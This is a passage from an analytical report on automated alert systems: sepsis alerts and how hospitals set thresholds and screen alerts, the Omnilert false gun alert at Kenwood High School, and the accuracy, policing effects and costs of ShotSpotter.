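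*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a trial of software that paged clinicians when recommended treatment was running late. Clinicians already suspected sepsis in all 1,377 patients, so the software made no predictions. The share of patients who received complete care within three hours rose from 17.1% to 22.7%. Mortality was 8.4% with paging and 8.3% without it, but the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on deaths.

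### Better models or better-organised responses

In the randomised trials, the most accurate models don't appear to have changed care the most, which suggests that accuracy doesn't explain the benefits of sepsis alerts.

| Trial | How the system identified patients | What happened next | Main change in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Machine learning model with an AUROC of 0.93 | Staff saw an alert | Median time to antibiotics 4 minutes shorter |
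| Epic's model | First version, with an average AUROC of 0.65 in outside tests | Staff saw an alert and a pharmacist received a notification | Median time to antibiotics 42 minutes shorter |
| SCREEN | Two of three bedside signs | A nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge the alert | Share of alerted patients given fluids within 12 hours doubled |
| Paging for late care | Clinicians' own suspicion | Clinicians received a page | Complete care up by 5.6 percentage points |

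The table shows that a weak model or a simple rule can speed up treatment when someone has a clear task after the alert. It doesn't prove that accuracy is unimportant, because the hospitals had different treatment times to begin with. The Thai hospital could not have saved 42 minutes when its median was already 50 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger reduction in deaths for machine learning alerts (44%) than for rule-based ones (27%). But the comparison depends on only four machine learning studies, one of them a randomised trial with 142 patients, and the difference is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also classified the trial of Epic's model as rule-based, although Epic fitted the model to patient data. In the same kind of comparison, alerts with treatment recommendations reduced deaths more than alerts that only warned of sepsis (37% against 22%), but that difference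 isn't significant either.

Hospitals seldom introduce an alert by itself. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review from 2020, had difficulty separating the effect of the alert from the effects of the response teams and standard treatment orders that came with it. The TREWS and COMPOSER teams trained staff, asked for their views and sent regular feedback on how the alerts were performing. That work might have produced some of the benefit even with a less accurate model.

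Accuracy still affects whether staff keep responding. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, contrasts TREWS with Epic's model. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS, but notes that the systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they had from hospitals. TREWS had a PPV of about 25% on later review of the records. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, but they might have evaluated fewer if the PPV had been 5%, however well the hospital had organised the response.

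If a hospital treats sepsis slowly and has no agreed procedure for responding to alerts, deciding who must see the patient after an alert, and how soon, is probably a cheaper first step than improving the model. A more accurate model helps most once staff follow such a procedure and false alarms take up much of their time.

### What false alarms do to patients

A false sepsis alert can harm the patient. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and *Clostridioides difficile* bowel infections. Fluids can harm people with heart or kidney failure, and a doctor who settles on sepsis may overlook the real illness.

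The evaluations of TREWS and COMPOSER didn't measure these harms. Henry and colleagues say they couldn't identify unnecessary prescriptions. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge they didn't study patients who turned out not to have sepsis, although false alarms probably led to many conversations with doctors. If 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were true and nurses escalated 55% of them all, at least 35 of every 55 escalated alerts were false. The reported results of the Thai trial and the trial of Epic's model cover only patients with sepsis, so they can't show harm to anyone else. The Copenhagen trial had the same gap because it excluded false alerts.

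It is often hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a patient needed treatment. In the paging trial, about 69% of patients had no positive culture, and clinicians stopped antibiotics early in about a third. A negative culture doesn't rule out infection, but these figures suggest that many patients treated for sepsis don't need a full course of antibiotics.

SCREEN provides the best evidence of harm because it counted outcomes among all patients on the wards. With visible alerts, the odds of a new *C. difficile* infection were 30% higher and the odds of starting dialysis 20% higher. Emergency calls for suspected cardiac arrest were also more common, although this may not reflect a real increase in arrests, according to HealthManagement.org's summary. But fewer patients acquired drug-resistant bacteria or needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and total days on antibiotics hardly changed.

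From these results, we can roughly calculate what each prevented death required. The second column uses the trial's main estimate of the benefit, and the third uses the lower end of its confidence interval, which is one death prevented for every 425 patients screened.

| For each death prevented | Main estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who triggered an alert | 30 | 62 |
| Additional patients given new antibiotics | 2.6 | 5.4 |
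| Additional *C. difficile* infections | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Additional patients starting dialysis | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The antibiotics row uses unadjusted figures, and the estimates of harm are also uncertain. The increase in dialysis is the most worrying result. Some patients whom the alert saved may have later needed dialysis, but even if all of them did, that would explain only about two-thirds of the increase on the main estimate. The rest could be due to treatment that followed the alerts, sicker patients arriving during the pandemic, or chance.

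Most people would accept three additional courses of antibiotics to prevent a death, but they might hesitate over three additional patients on dialysis, particularly if those patients never had sepsis. To set its threshold, a hospital needs to know how much of the harm comes from false alerts and how much from true ones, which the results don't show. If most of the harm comes from false alerts, raising the threshold would avoid much of it. If it comes from treating real sepsis more aggressively, a higher threshold would mainly keep patients from getting treatment they need, and the hospital should change the treatment instead.

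## Hospital alerts limited to what staff can handle

The TREWS and COMPOSER teams chose thresholds that would catch 80% of sepsis cases. Other hospitals also considered how many alerts their staff could handle, and some assign nurses to check each alert before it reaches a doctor.

### A daily limit on false alerts

Intermountain Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Utah, introduced a sepsis alert in its emergency department in 2009. The hospital had overestimated how well an earlier rule-based tool would perform, and its prompts for triage nurses to consider infection had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes how the hospital tried to avoid repeating these problems.

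Clinicians' targets for the new alert were to find 80% of sepsis patients and raise fewer than 15 false alerts a day. With about 200 patients a day, the second target meant a false alarm rate of about 7.2%, but clinicians found a daily count easier to judge.

The model estimated the probability of sepsis from a few routine measurements, including blood pressure, temperature and white blood cell count. If the estimate reached 0.05, the system paged and emailed the charge nurse, who coordinates the department's nurses. Brown and colleagues tested the model on 93,773 visits over 15 months, of which 352 involved sepsis. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

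| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alerts a day | Extra false alerts for each extra case found, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.330 | 54.3% | 3.3 | n/a |
| 0.097 | 70.2% | 6.4 | 26 |
| 0.050 (used) | 76.4% | 9.6 | 66 |
| 0.036 | 80.1% | 12.0 | 84 |
| 0.026 | 85.2% | 15.0 | 75 |
| 0.017 | 89.2% | 20.3 | 174 |

The team chose a threshold of 0.05 to avoid alert fatigue, and sensitivity fell just short of 80%. In hindsight, a threshold of 0.036 would have met both targets. It would have found 13 more patients in 15 months, with about 84 more false alerts for each. That might be worthwhile if the charge nurse only glances at a chart, but the study didn't report what nurses did after an alert or whether doctors had already recognised these patients.

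The scores were poorly calibrated. Only about 1.2% of the patients who scored between 0.036 and 0.05 had sepsis. Brown and colleagues knew that this type of model has calibration problems, so they didn't interpret the threshold as a 5% risk. The PPV was 5.8%, but the study counted only severe cases that went straight to intensive care. Some of the "false" alerts were probably for patients with milder sepsis who also needed treatment.

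Clinicians tended to reject alerts based on vital signs alone. Hoping to improve compliance, the team moved the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival, when more white blood cell counts would be available. This gave clinicians half an hour less warning and hardly changed accuracy, but they trusted the alerts much more.

The triage nurses continued their own screening, which found 54% of cases. They caught 22 patients whom the model missed, and the model caught 100 whom they missed. Together, the nurses and the model found 83% of cases, which is above the target, but they could have raised up to 16 false alerts a day.

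The workload at Intermountain was fairly steady, with monthly averages of 8.5 to 12.8 false alerts a day, even during the 2009 influenza pandemic. By contrast, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's model in April 2020, within weeks of its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many.

### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

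Kaiser Permanente, a US health care organisation, runs 21 hospitals in Northern California. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates the risk that a ward patient will need an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or die on the ward, within 12 hours.

Before a pilot at two hospitals, a working group studied how different thresholds would affect clinicians' workload. The hospitals agreed on a threshold of 8% risk, according to *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016). Clinicians would have to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who deteriorated, which they considered acceptable. If the scores are calibrated, an 8% threshold implies that a missed deterioration is 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary evaluation.

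Kaiser also used workload to compare models. In *Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score*, Kipnis, Turk and colleagues (2016) set each of three scores to produce one alert a day in a unit of 35 patients. Kaiser's model caught 49% of deteriorations, compared with 44% for eCART, another electronic score, and 40% for the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a standard bedside score. These percentages are more useful to a hospital than the AUROCs of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.76 because they show how many more patients the same staff could find. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* extends this approach to P-WIN, a warning system for children, by plotting alerts per patient per day against the share of deteriorations caught, at every threshold and with different waiting periods between alerts.

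Dummett and colleagues report a sensitivity of 25% for Kaiser's model at the 8% threshold. The published reports don't explain why this is lower than the 49%. The 25% may count only alerts in the 12 hours before a deterioration, since Kipnis and colleagues found that about half of alerts came in that window. Either way, the system misses at least half of deteriorations, so the pilot hospitals kept their usual ways of calling for help.

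During the pilot, ward staff could see the scores in the patient's record. The system updated them every six hours, partly to limit alert fatigue, according to Escobar, Turk and colleagues (2016), in *Piloting electronic medical record–based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals*. The two hospitals averaged two and four alerts a day. When Kaiser expanded the programme, it removed the scores from ward staff's screens and gave the job of monitoring them to a remote team, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) describe in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*

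The model now updates its scores every hour. When a patient's score reaches the threshold, a remote nurse reviews the chart and, if the risk looks real, contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse. That nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor, who may change the treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checks that these steps have happened.

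Staff elsewhere often screen alerts informally. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, a British study of the updated NEWS, notes that ward staff using paper charts often disregard alerts, rightly or wrongly, while electronic records send them all automatically. Kaiser makes screening an assigned job, so managers can review how well the nurses do it.

It is also expensive. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by a US government health agency, says each hospital needs 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses, which is enough to keep one on duty around the clock. That comes to 88 nurses across the 21 hospitals, not counting the remote team. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *National recognition for Kaiser Permanente early alert system* reports a total of more than 16,000 alerts a year, or about two a day for each hospital. The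 rapid response nurses also check on other high-risk patients, so only part of their cost is due to the alerts.

### Deaths after the programme expanded

Kaiser introduced the programme at its other 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the threshold before the hospital had the programme.

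Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for severity of illness, trends over time and differences between hospitals, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimated the absolute reduction at 3.8 percentage points, or about one death prevented for every 26 patients who reached the threshold.

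The staggered introduction helps separate the programme's effect from general improvements in care, because some hospitals had the programme while others were still waiting for it. But Kaiser chose the order at random only for the first three hospitals, and based the rest on logistics and geography.

The researchers also found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign checks or treatments that could explain the fall in deaths. They acknowledge that a broader change in the organisation's culture might have caused it.

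The results for individual hospitals give another reason for caution. Mortality after an alert fell at all 19, but by more at those that joined last. At the first five hospitals, it fell from about 21% to 16%. At the eight that joined in the study's final six months, it fell from about 20% to 12%, although their staff had the least experience with the programme. A general decline in deaths could explain part of this. So could incomplete follow-up, because some alerts may have come too late for patients to be followed for a full 30 days, and the researchers counted patients with unknown outcomes as survivors.

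Mortality among patients who never reached the alert threshold was no higher with the programme (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). This is some evidence that staff didn't give these patients less attention, either because they were busy with alerted patients or because the absence of an alert reassured them.

Kaiser Permanente (2026) reports that the programme still runs in all 21 hospitals with remote nurse review and saves about 500 lives a year. It presents no new data, and the figure is close to the 2020 study's estimate of 520 (confidence interval 209 to 831). That estimate may be slightly high, because the study's rate of 3.0 deaths prevented per 1,000 eligible patients would come to about 460 for its roughly 153,000 hospital stays a year.

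### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Earlier alerts at the hospital had caused alarm fatigue without improving patients' outcomes. The hospital sent the Sepsis Watch alerts to rapid response nurses instead of the department's own staff. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the design.

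A nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors a tablet that lists every patient in the emergency department, colour-coded by risk. If a patient meets the criteria for sepsis, or the model predicts a high risk that they soon will, the nurse reads the chart and calls the emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse follows up to make sure tests and antibiotics aren't late.

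The team set the threshold based on positive predictive value (PPV) and the number of alerts. They agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 7 patients were at high risk and another 14 met the sepsis criteria, which is less than one an hour in total, so the limit left ample room for busy hours. Before the launch, the system ran silently for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold.

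Building and introducing the system took about 8,000 staff hours, and making it work each day took further effort. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. The nurses had learned to get busy doctors' attention by discussing several patients in one call, avoiding calls during shift changes, and mentioning details that showed they had read the chart. Some doctors initially feared that they could be sued if they received a call and decided not to treat.

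The calls could also delay the warning. Nurses felt uneasy about calling with little information, so they sometimes waited for more results. A doctor who was resuscitating another patient might be unavailable for an hour or two. Nurses also deferred to doctors who weren't worried about sepsis, because only the doctors could see the patient.

Doctors found the Sepsis Watch calls disruptive, but said they paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up. Like Epic's first model, Sepsis Watch uses clinicians' actions as inputs, and one doctor complained that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call an hour later. Another doctor received no call about two patients who went to intensive care.

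After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients whom doctors were already treating or had clearly ruled out. This reduced interruptions without raising the threshold, and most of the calls it removed were unlikely to change care.

Some doctors said that expecting a call made them more alert to sepsis, which is the opposite of relying on the system. However, four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to design the system, and the nurses who used it were more positive than the doctors they called. Sendak and colleagues planned to compare treatment and deaths before and after the launch, but their report contains no results for patients.

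The model itself seems to work outside Duke. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 past encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25. Most alerts would therefore be false at many thresholds, and Summa would still need someone to screen them. Because the study used past records, it did not test whether nurses and doctors at Summa could work together as they do at Duke.

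### What a screening step does to the numbers

A screener is one more detector in series, so sensitivity falls again, in proportion to the share of true alerts that the screener passes on (*s*). In return, the responder sees a higher PPV, which also depends on the share of false alerts that the screener passes on (*f*):

Odds that a passed alert is real = odds before screening × *s* ÷ *f*

Suppose a nurse screens the alerts from setting A of the invented system, passing on 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. This multiplies the odds that a passed-on alert is real by 4.5, which raises the PPV from 22% to 56%.

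| Per 100,000 cases | Setting A, no screening | Setting A, with screening | Setting B, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events that reach the responder | 850 | 765 | 700 |
| Events the model misses | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Events the screener rejects | n/a | 85 | n/a |
| False alarms that reach the responder | 2,970 | 594 | 495 |
| PPV for the responder | 22% | 56% | 59% |
| Alerts to screen | n/a | 3,820 | n/a |

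With screening, the lower threshold finds 65 more events than setting B, and the alerts that reach the responder are almost as likely to be true. But if the screener forwarded fewer than 82% of true alerts, the hospital would find more events by using setting B without a screener.

Compared with sending every alert from setting A, screening spares the responder 2,376 false alarms but loses 85 events. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the lost events offset 1,700 of the false alarms avoided. That leaves a benefit equal to avoiding 676 false alarms in return for 3,820 checks, so screening is worthwhile only if a check is less than about 18% as burdensome as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes up half an hour of the responder's time, a check by someone on similar pay has to take less than about five minutes. If a miss is worse than about 28 false alarms, this screener does more harm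 than good even if the checks are no burden at all.

This comparison assumes that responders act on every alert. If they act on 95% of the true alerts after screening, they reach 727 events. Without screening, they would have to act on at least 86% of the true alerts to reach as many. If frequent false alarms push the response rate below 86%, as research on alert fatigue suggests they might, responders reach more events with screening.

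Screening delays every true alert that the screener passes on. Kaiser's rapid response nurses have up to three hours to act on an alert, which is tolerable when the model predicts deterioration over the next 12 hours. During an emergency call about a cardiac arrest, a two-minute check could reduce the chance of survival by about a fifth. Screening smoke detections falls between the two, because a few minutes matter less when nobody else would report the fire for an hour.

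A screener's average performance can also hide errors in the most important cases. The nurse reads much of the same record that the model used, so the two may make the same mistakes. Early in an illness, a patient's vital signs may still look normal, and the nurse may reject the alert or wait for more results. Often the doctor has not yet recognised the illness in these patients either. A nurse could forward 90% of true alerts to the doctor but far fewer of those that would have changed what the doctor did.

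The published reports on Kaiser's programme and Sepsis Watch don't include the share of alerts that nurses screen out, or how many of the patients in those alerts later became seriously ill. COMPOSER's nurses forwarded about 55% of alerts. Boussina and colleagues chose nurses for this role partly because nurses often open patients' charts, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. In that emergency department, sending alerts straight to doctors might have caused longer delays than the screening did.

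## Gun and gunshot alerts that send police

A false gun or gunshot alert can send armed officers to someone who has done nothing wrong. Two US systems carry this risk: Omnilert, which searches camera images for guns, and ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire. By comparison, a false wildfire alert mostly takes up staff time, and a false sepsis alert can lead to unnecessary treatment.

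### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He put the empty crisp packet in his pocket. Minutes later, The Baltimore Banner reported, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the packet.

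Omnilert's software searches images from the county's school cameras for people holding objects that resemble guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that when the software's estimate reaches a set threshold, the company's staff review the image before forwarding it to the school system. The school system's safety staff then check it and decide whether to call the police.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives an official timeline.

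| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The school system's head of safety, a school safety manager and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

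The principal did not know about the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner's summary of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said they had tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after learning that police had cleared the school grounds.

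Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it. School superintendent Myriam Rogers also said the program had done what it was supposed to do by sending an alert for people to check, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. A school spokesperson at first said the principal had followed protocol. The school system later clarified that principals should contact the central safety office and receive alerts only for awareness.

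### Overtrust or a lost correction

People at four points could have trusted the alert too much. Omnilert's reviewers accepted it, possibly because of automation bias, but the inspector general found that they filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, so they weren't approving everything. The image may also have been misleading. Omnilert's spokesperson said it still looked like a gun to most people, while several officers at the scene thought it looked more like a packet. But the officers already knew what Allen had been holding, so they might have judged it differently at 7:04.

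The school system's safety team rejected the alert within two minutes. The principal, who saw the alert without the correction, reported it 11 minutes later. By the time the report reached patrol officers, it had changed to one of a suspicious person with a weapon. Their department already had the correction because its representative had helped cancel the alert.

The armed response therefore happened mainly because the correction was not passed on. Some overtrust in the AI may have contributed, but the principal needed to know that the safety team had ruled out a gun. A cancellation that replaced the original image on every recipient's phone would have made that clear, while a general warning to trust the AI less would not.

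The number of recipients also matters. In a screening step like those in hospitals, an alert normally has to pass each reviewer in turn. At Kenwood, the alert also reached people who could call the police without going through the safety team. If the system sent 15 people each of 3,000 alerts that needed no police response, there would be 45,000 chances for one person's mistake to send armed officers.

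The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app, and training staff twice a year. Investigators could not verify reports that principals were trained before the system went live, because nobody supplied attendance records. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its school security team. Its head of school security says the district has had no false positives. He probably means that no false alarm has led to a police response, since he also describes the system flagging students with toy guns.

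Sending alerts to fewer people can delay a lockdown, because a principal who gets no alert can't lock the doors while the safety team reviews the image. A district could let principals start a lockdown but route all requests for police through the safety team.

### How accurate the gun alerts are

Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded to Baltimore County schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Reviewers had already filtered out 96% of the software's detections, so fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original detections needed police.

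These figures do not give the system's PPV because, as Matthews points out, some alerts that did not require police showed replica weapons or objects worth checking. But the figures do cast doubt on whether the software's scores can be read as probabilities. Allen and three friends allege in a lawsuit that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If that score was calibrated, nine in ten images with the same score would show a gun. That rate is hard to reconcile with so few alerts requiring police, unless nearly all the others scored much lower or showed guns that staff could deal with themselves.

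The inspector general also found that the software showed no bias, because it analyses objects and doesn't consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather remains sceptical, questioning whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Leaving race out of the analysis does not guarantee equal error rates. To check for bias, investigators would need to compare how often the system raises false alarms about students of different races, and how often staff then call the police.

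Omnilert also missed a gun in January 2025, when a 17-year-old killed a fellow student and himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. District officials blamed the position of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. Lowering the alert threshold would not have helped if no camera had a usable view of the gun.

Both errors led to lawsuits in 2026. A student injured at Antioch sued Omnilert in May, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed such limitations. The four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials on 17 November. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection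 System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the school system still supports the technology.

### How a ShotSpotter alert reaches the police

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones on buildings and streetlights. When several microphones pick up a bang, software checks whether it resembles gunfire and calculates the location from the direction of the sound and the differences in its arrival times. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Fireworks are a common source of error.

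In Chicago, an analyst at a police district centre passed each alert to the city's emergency dispatchers, who sent officers immediately. The dispatchers gave alerts the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls. Officers had to search within 25 metres of the reported location for victims, witnesses and evidence.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined all 50,176 alerts that led to a police dispatch between January 2020 and May 2021. The categories in the table overlap.

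| Recorded result | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| At least one person stopped | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| At least one person patted down | 825 | 1.6% |
| At least one gun recovered during a stop | 152 | 0.3% |
| No outcome recorded | 8,346 | 16.6% |

Leaving out the alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share with evidence of a gun crime to 10.9%. Police records were incomplete, so officers may have stopped more people than the table shows.

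### Absence of evidence

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that an alert without physical evidence isn't necessarily false, because the shooter may have picked up the shell casings or witnesses may have left before the police arrived. The company treats the recording itself as evidence of gunfire. It says an outside analytics firm found that 0.5% of alerts across all SoundThinking customers were false. It also says its contracts guarantee 90% accuracy.

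The company is right that the inspector general's figures can't be read as a PPV of about 10%. But its own figure is also hard to interpret, because the article doesn't explain how the firm determined whether guns had been fired. When officers find nothing, they usually can't tell whether the shooter left or the noise was a firework. The PPV will be very high if such alerts are counted as correct and very low if they are counted as false.

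The true figure could be even lower than 10%. About 1,000 of the 4,556 gun crimes were weapons charges such as unlawful possession, and officers could have found some of those guns after a firework set off the alert.

Comparing alerts with 911 calls about gunfire is one way to test the company's explanation, since shell casings and witnesses can disappear in either case. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) covers a year-long pilot in North Carolina with 1,447 reports of gunfire, 282 of them confirmed. According to the published percentages, police confirmed about 9% of the reports that came only from ShotSpotter, compared with 34% of those that included a 911 call. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many ShotSpotter-only alerts were false, because people may be more likely to call 911 about shootings that leave a victim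 or other evidence.

Durham also provides a rare estimate of misses. ShotSpotter sent alerts for only 26 of the 52 known incidents in which someone was shot, while 911 callers reported 50. At most two of these incidents could therefore have come to police attention through the sensors alone. SoundThinking, by contrast, claims that it alerted Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. Chicago residents may call 911 less often, but some calls might also have been logged under a different event number from the alert.

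### When frequent alerts become grounds for suspicion

The inspector general found that alerts affected how Chicago officers treated people even when the officers were not responding to an alert. Investigators read a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert by event number. In 10 of them, officers gave the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for how they conducted it. Only one of those 10 stops led to an arrest.

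In one case, a man made a rude gesture and shouted at officers, who noticed a heavy object in his pocket. They wrote that the many alerts and gang activity nearby made them think it could be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon.

If the sample is representative, officers gave this kind of reason in about 190 of the 1,366 such reports, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. This reasoning means a false alarm can affect people long after officers have left the scene. If fireworks often trigger alerts on one street, its residents may face more suspicion than people on an equally safe street with fewer alerts.

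This differs from alert fatigue because the officers treated the accumulated alerts as evidence about everyone in the area, even though physical evidence had never confirmed most of them.

Later research in Chicago and Kansas City, summarized by the National Institute of Justice, found no increase in police enforcement after ShotSpotter alerts compared with 911 calls. This is evidence against the idea that alerts make officers more aggressive when they respond. But comparing responses would not necessarily detect stops that officers justify by citing the number of past alerts.

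### Faster responses, but little effect on crime

Several studies have found that ShotSpotter gets police to gunfire sooner. In Durham, the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes compared with the rest of the city. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a Kansas City study in which alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident.

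The evidence on crime is less favourable. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared police districts that received the system with a weighted combination of similar areas without it. It found no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other serious gun crimes, but police recovered more guns. Most earlier studies also found no reduction in gun crimes with confirmed victims, but studies estimated reductions of 24% in violent gun crime in Winston-Salem and 46% in aggravated assaults with a firearm in Cincinnati.

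Faster responses could save victims even if they don't prevent shootings. According to a Star Tribune editorial, the University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of boundaries between police districts with and without ShotSpotter. Overall, 17% of victims died, but the share was about 4 percentage points lower with the system. SoundThinking reports that the researchers estimated a roughly three-in-four chance that the system was saving about 85 lives a year.

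That would be a large benefit for a system that cost Chicago about $9 million a year, or roughly $105,000 per life saved. But the estimate is uncertain and hard to reconcile with Connealy and colleagues' results. If the system cut the share of victims who died by almost a quarter and the number of shootings stayed the same, fatal shootings should also have fallen by almost a quarter. Their study ended in 2019, though, and may have been too imprecise to detect some reductions in deaths.

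Residents might also rely on the sensors and stop calling 911, which would make missed gunshots more harmful. A Pittsburgh audit found that 911 calls about gunfire had fallen by half since the city installed ShotSpotter, and studies in St. Louis and Kansas City also found fewer calls. Connealy and colleagues found no change in Chicago. Less gunfire could explain some of the decline in the other cities, so the drop in calls alone doesn't show that residents are relying on the sensors.

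### People waiting for other help

Officers investigating an alert are unavailable for other emergencies. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) compared Chicago districts before and after they received ShotSpotter. For 911 calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

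In their 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares estimated that ShotSpotter delayed dispatch to the most urgent calls by about one minute and officers' arrival by about two. Chicago averaged 70 ShotSpotter dispatches a day, which took about 75 hours of officers' time. Delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as one would expect if the alerts caused them. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls, so the evidence on dispatch delays is stronger. Chicago also introduced ShotSpotter at roughly the same time as it opened the district centres that handled alerts, and these centres may have changed how police worked in other ways.

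Chicago switched off ShotSpotter in September 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending the contract. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police then responded 4.2 minutes faster to urgent calls unrelated to gunfire in areas that used to have sensors. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, points out that the report compares spring and summer with autumn and winter, and that responses also became about 2 minutes faster elsewhere. SoundThinking's article puts the remaining difference at 2.2 minutes, close to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found, but seasonal differences between the areas could explain some or all of it.

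SoundThinking also objects to leaving out gunshot calls. Leaving them out would be a flaw in an overall assessment of the system, but it is appropriate for measuring how the alerts affect people with other emergencies.

### Who pays for a false alarm

The cost rule gives a different threshold for each response to the same alert. The ratios below are invented to illustrate this for a school gun detector.

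| Response to the alert | Unnecessary responses that are as bad as one missed gun | Lowest probability of a gun that justifies the response |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer looks at the image | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| School staff go to see the student | 500 | 0.2% |
| Armed police stop the student | 20 | 4.8% |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded in Baltimore County required police. At that rate, sending armed officers to every forwarded alert would make sense only if a missed gun were at least 99 times as bad as stopping an innocent teenager at gunpoint. Some parents who fear a school shooting might accept that ratio. But the safety team had already examined the Kenwood image and ruled out a gun, so a gun was much less likely than in a typical forwarded alert.

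As with screened hospital alerts, the software can flag weak evidence if the decision to send police requires much stronger evidence. At Kenwood, a report based on a cancelled alert bypassed that decision and led to the most harmful response.

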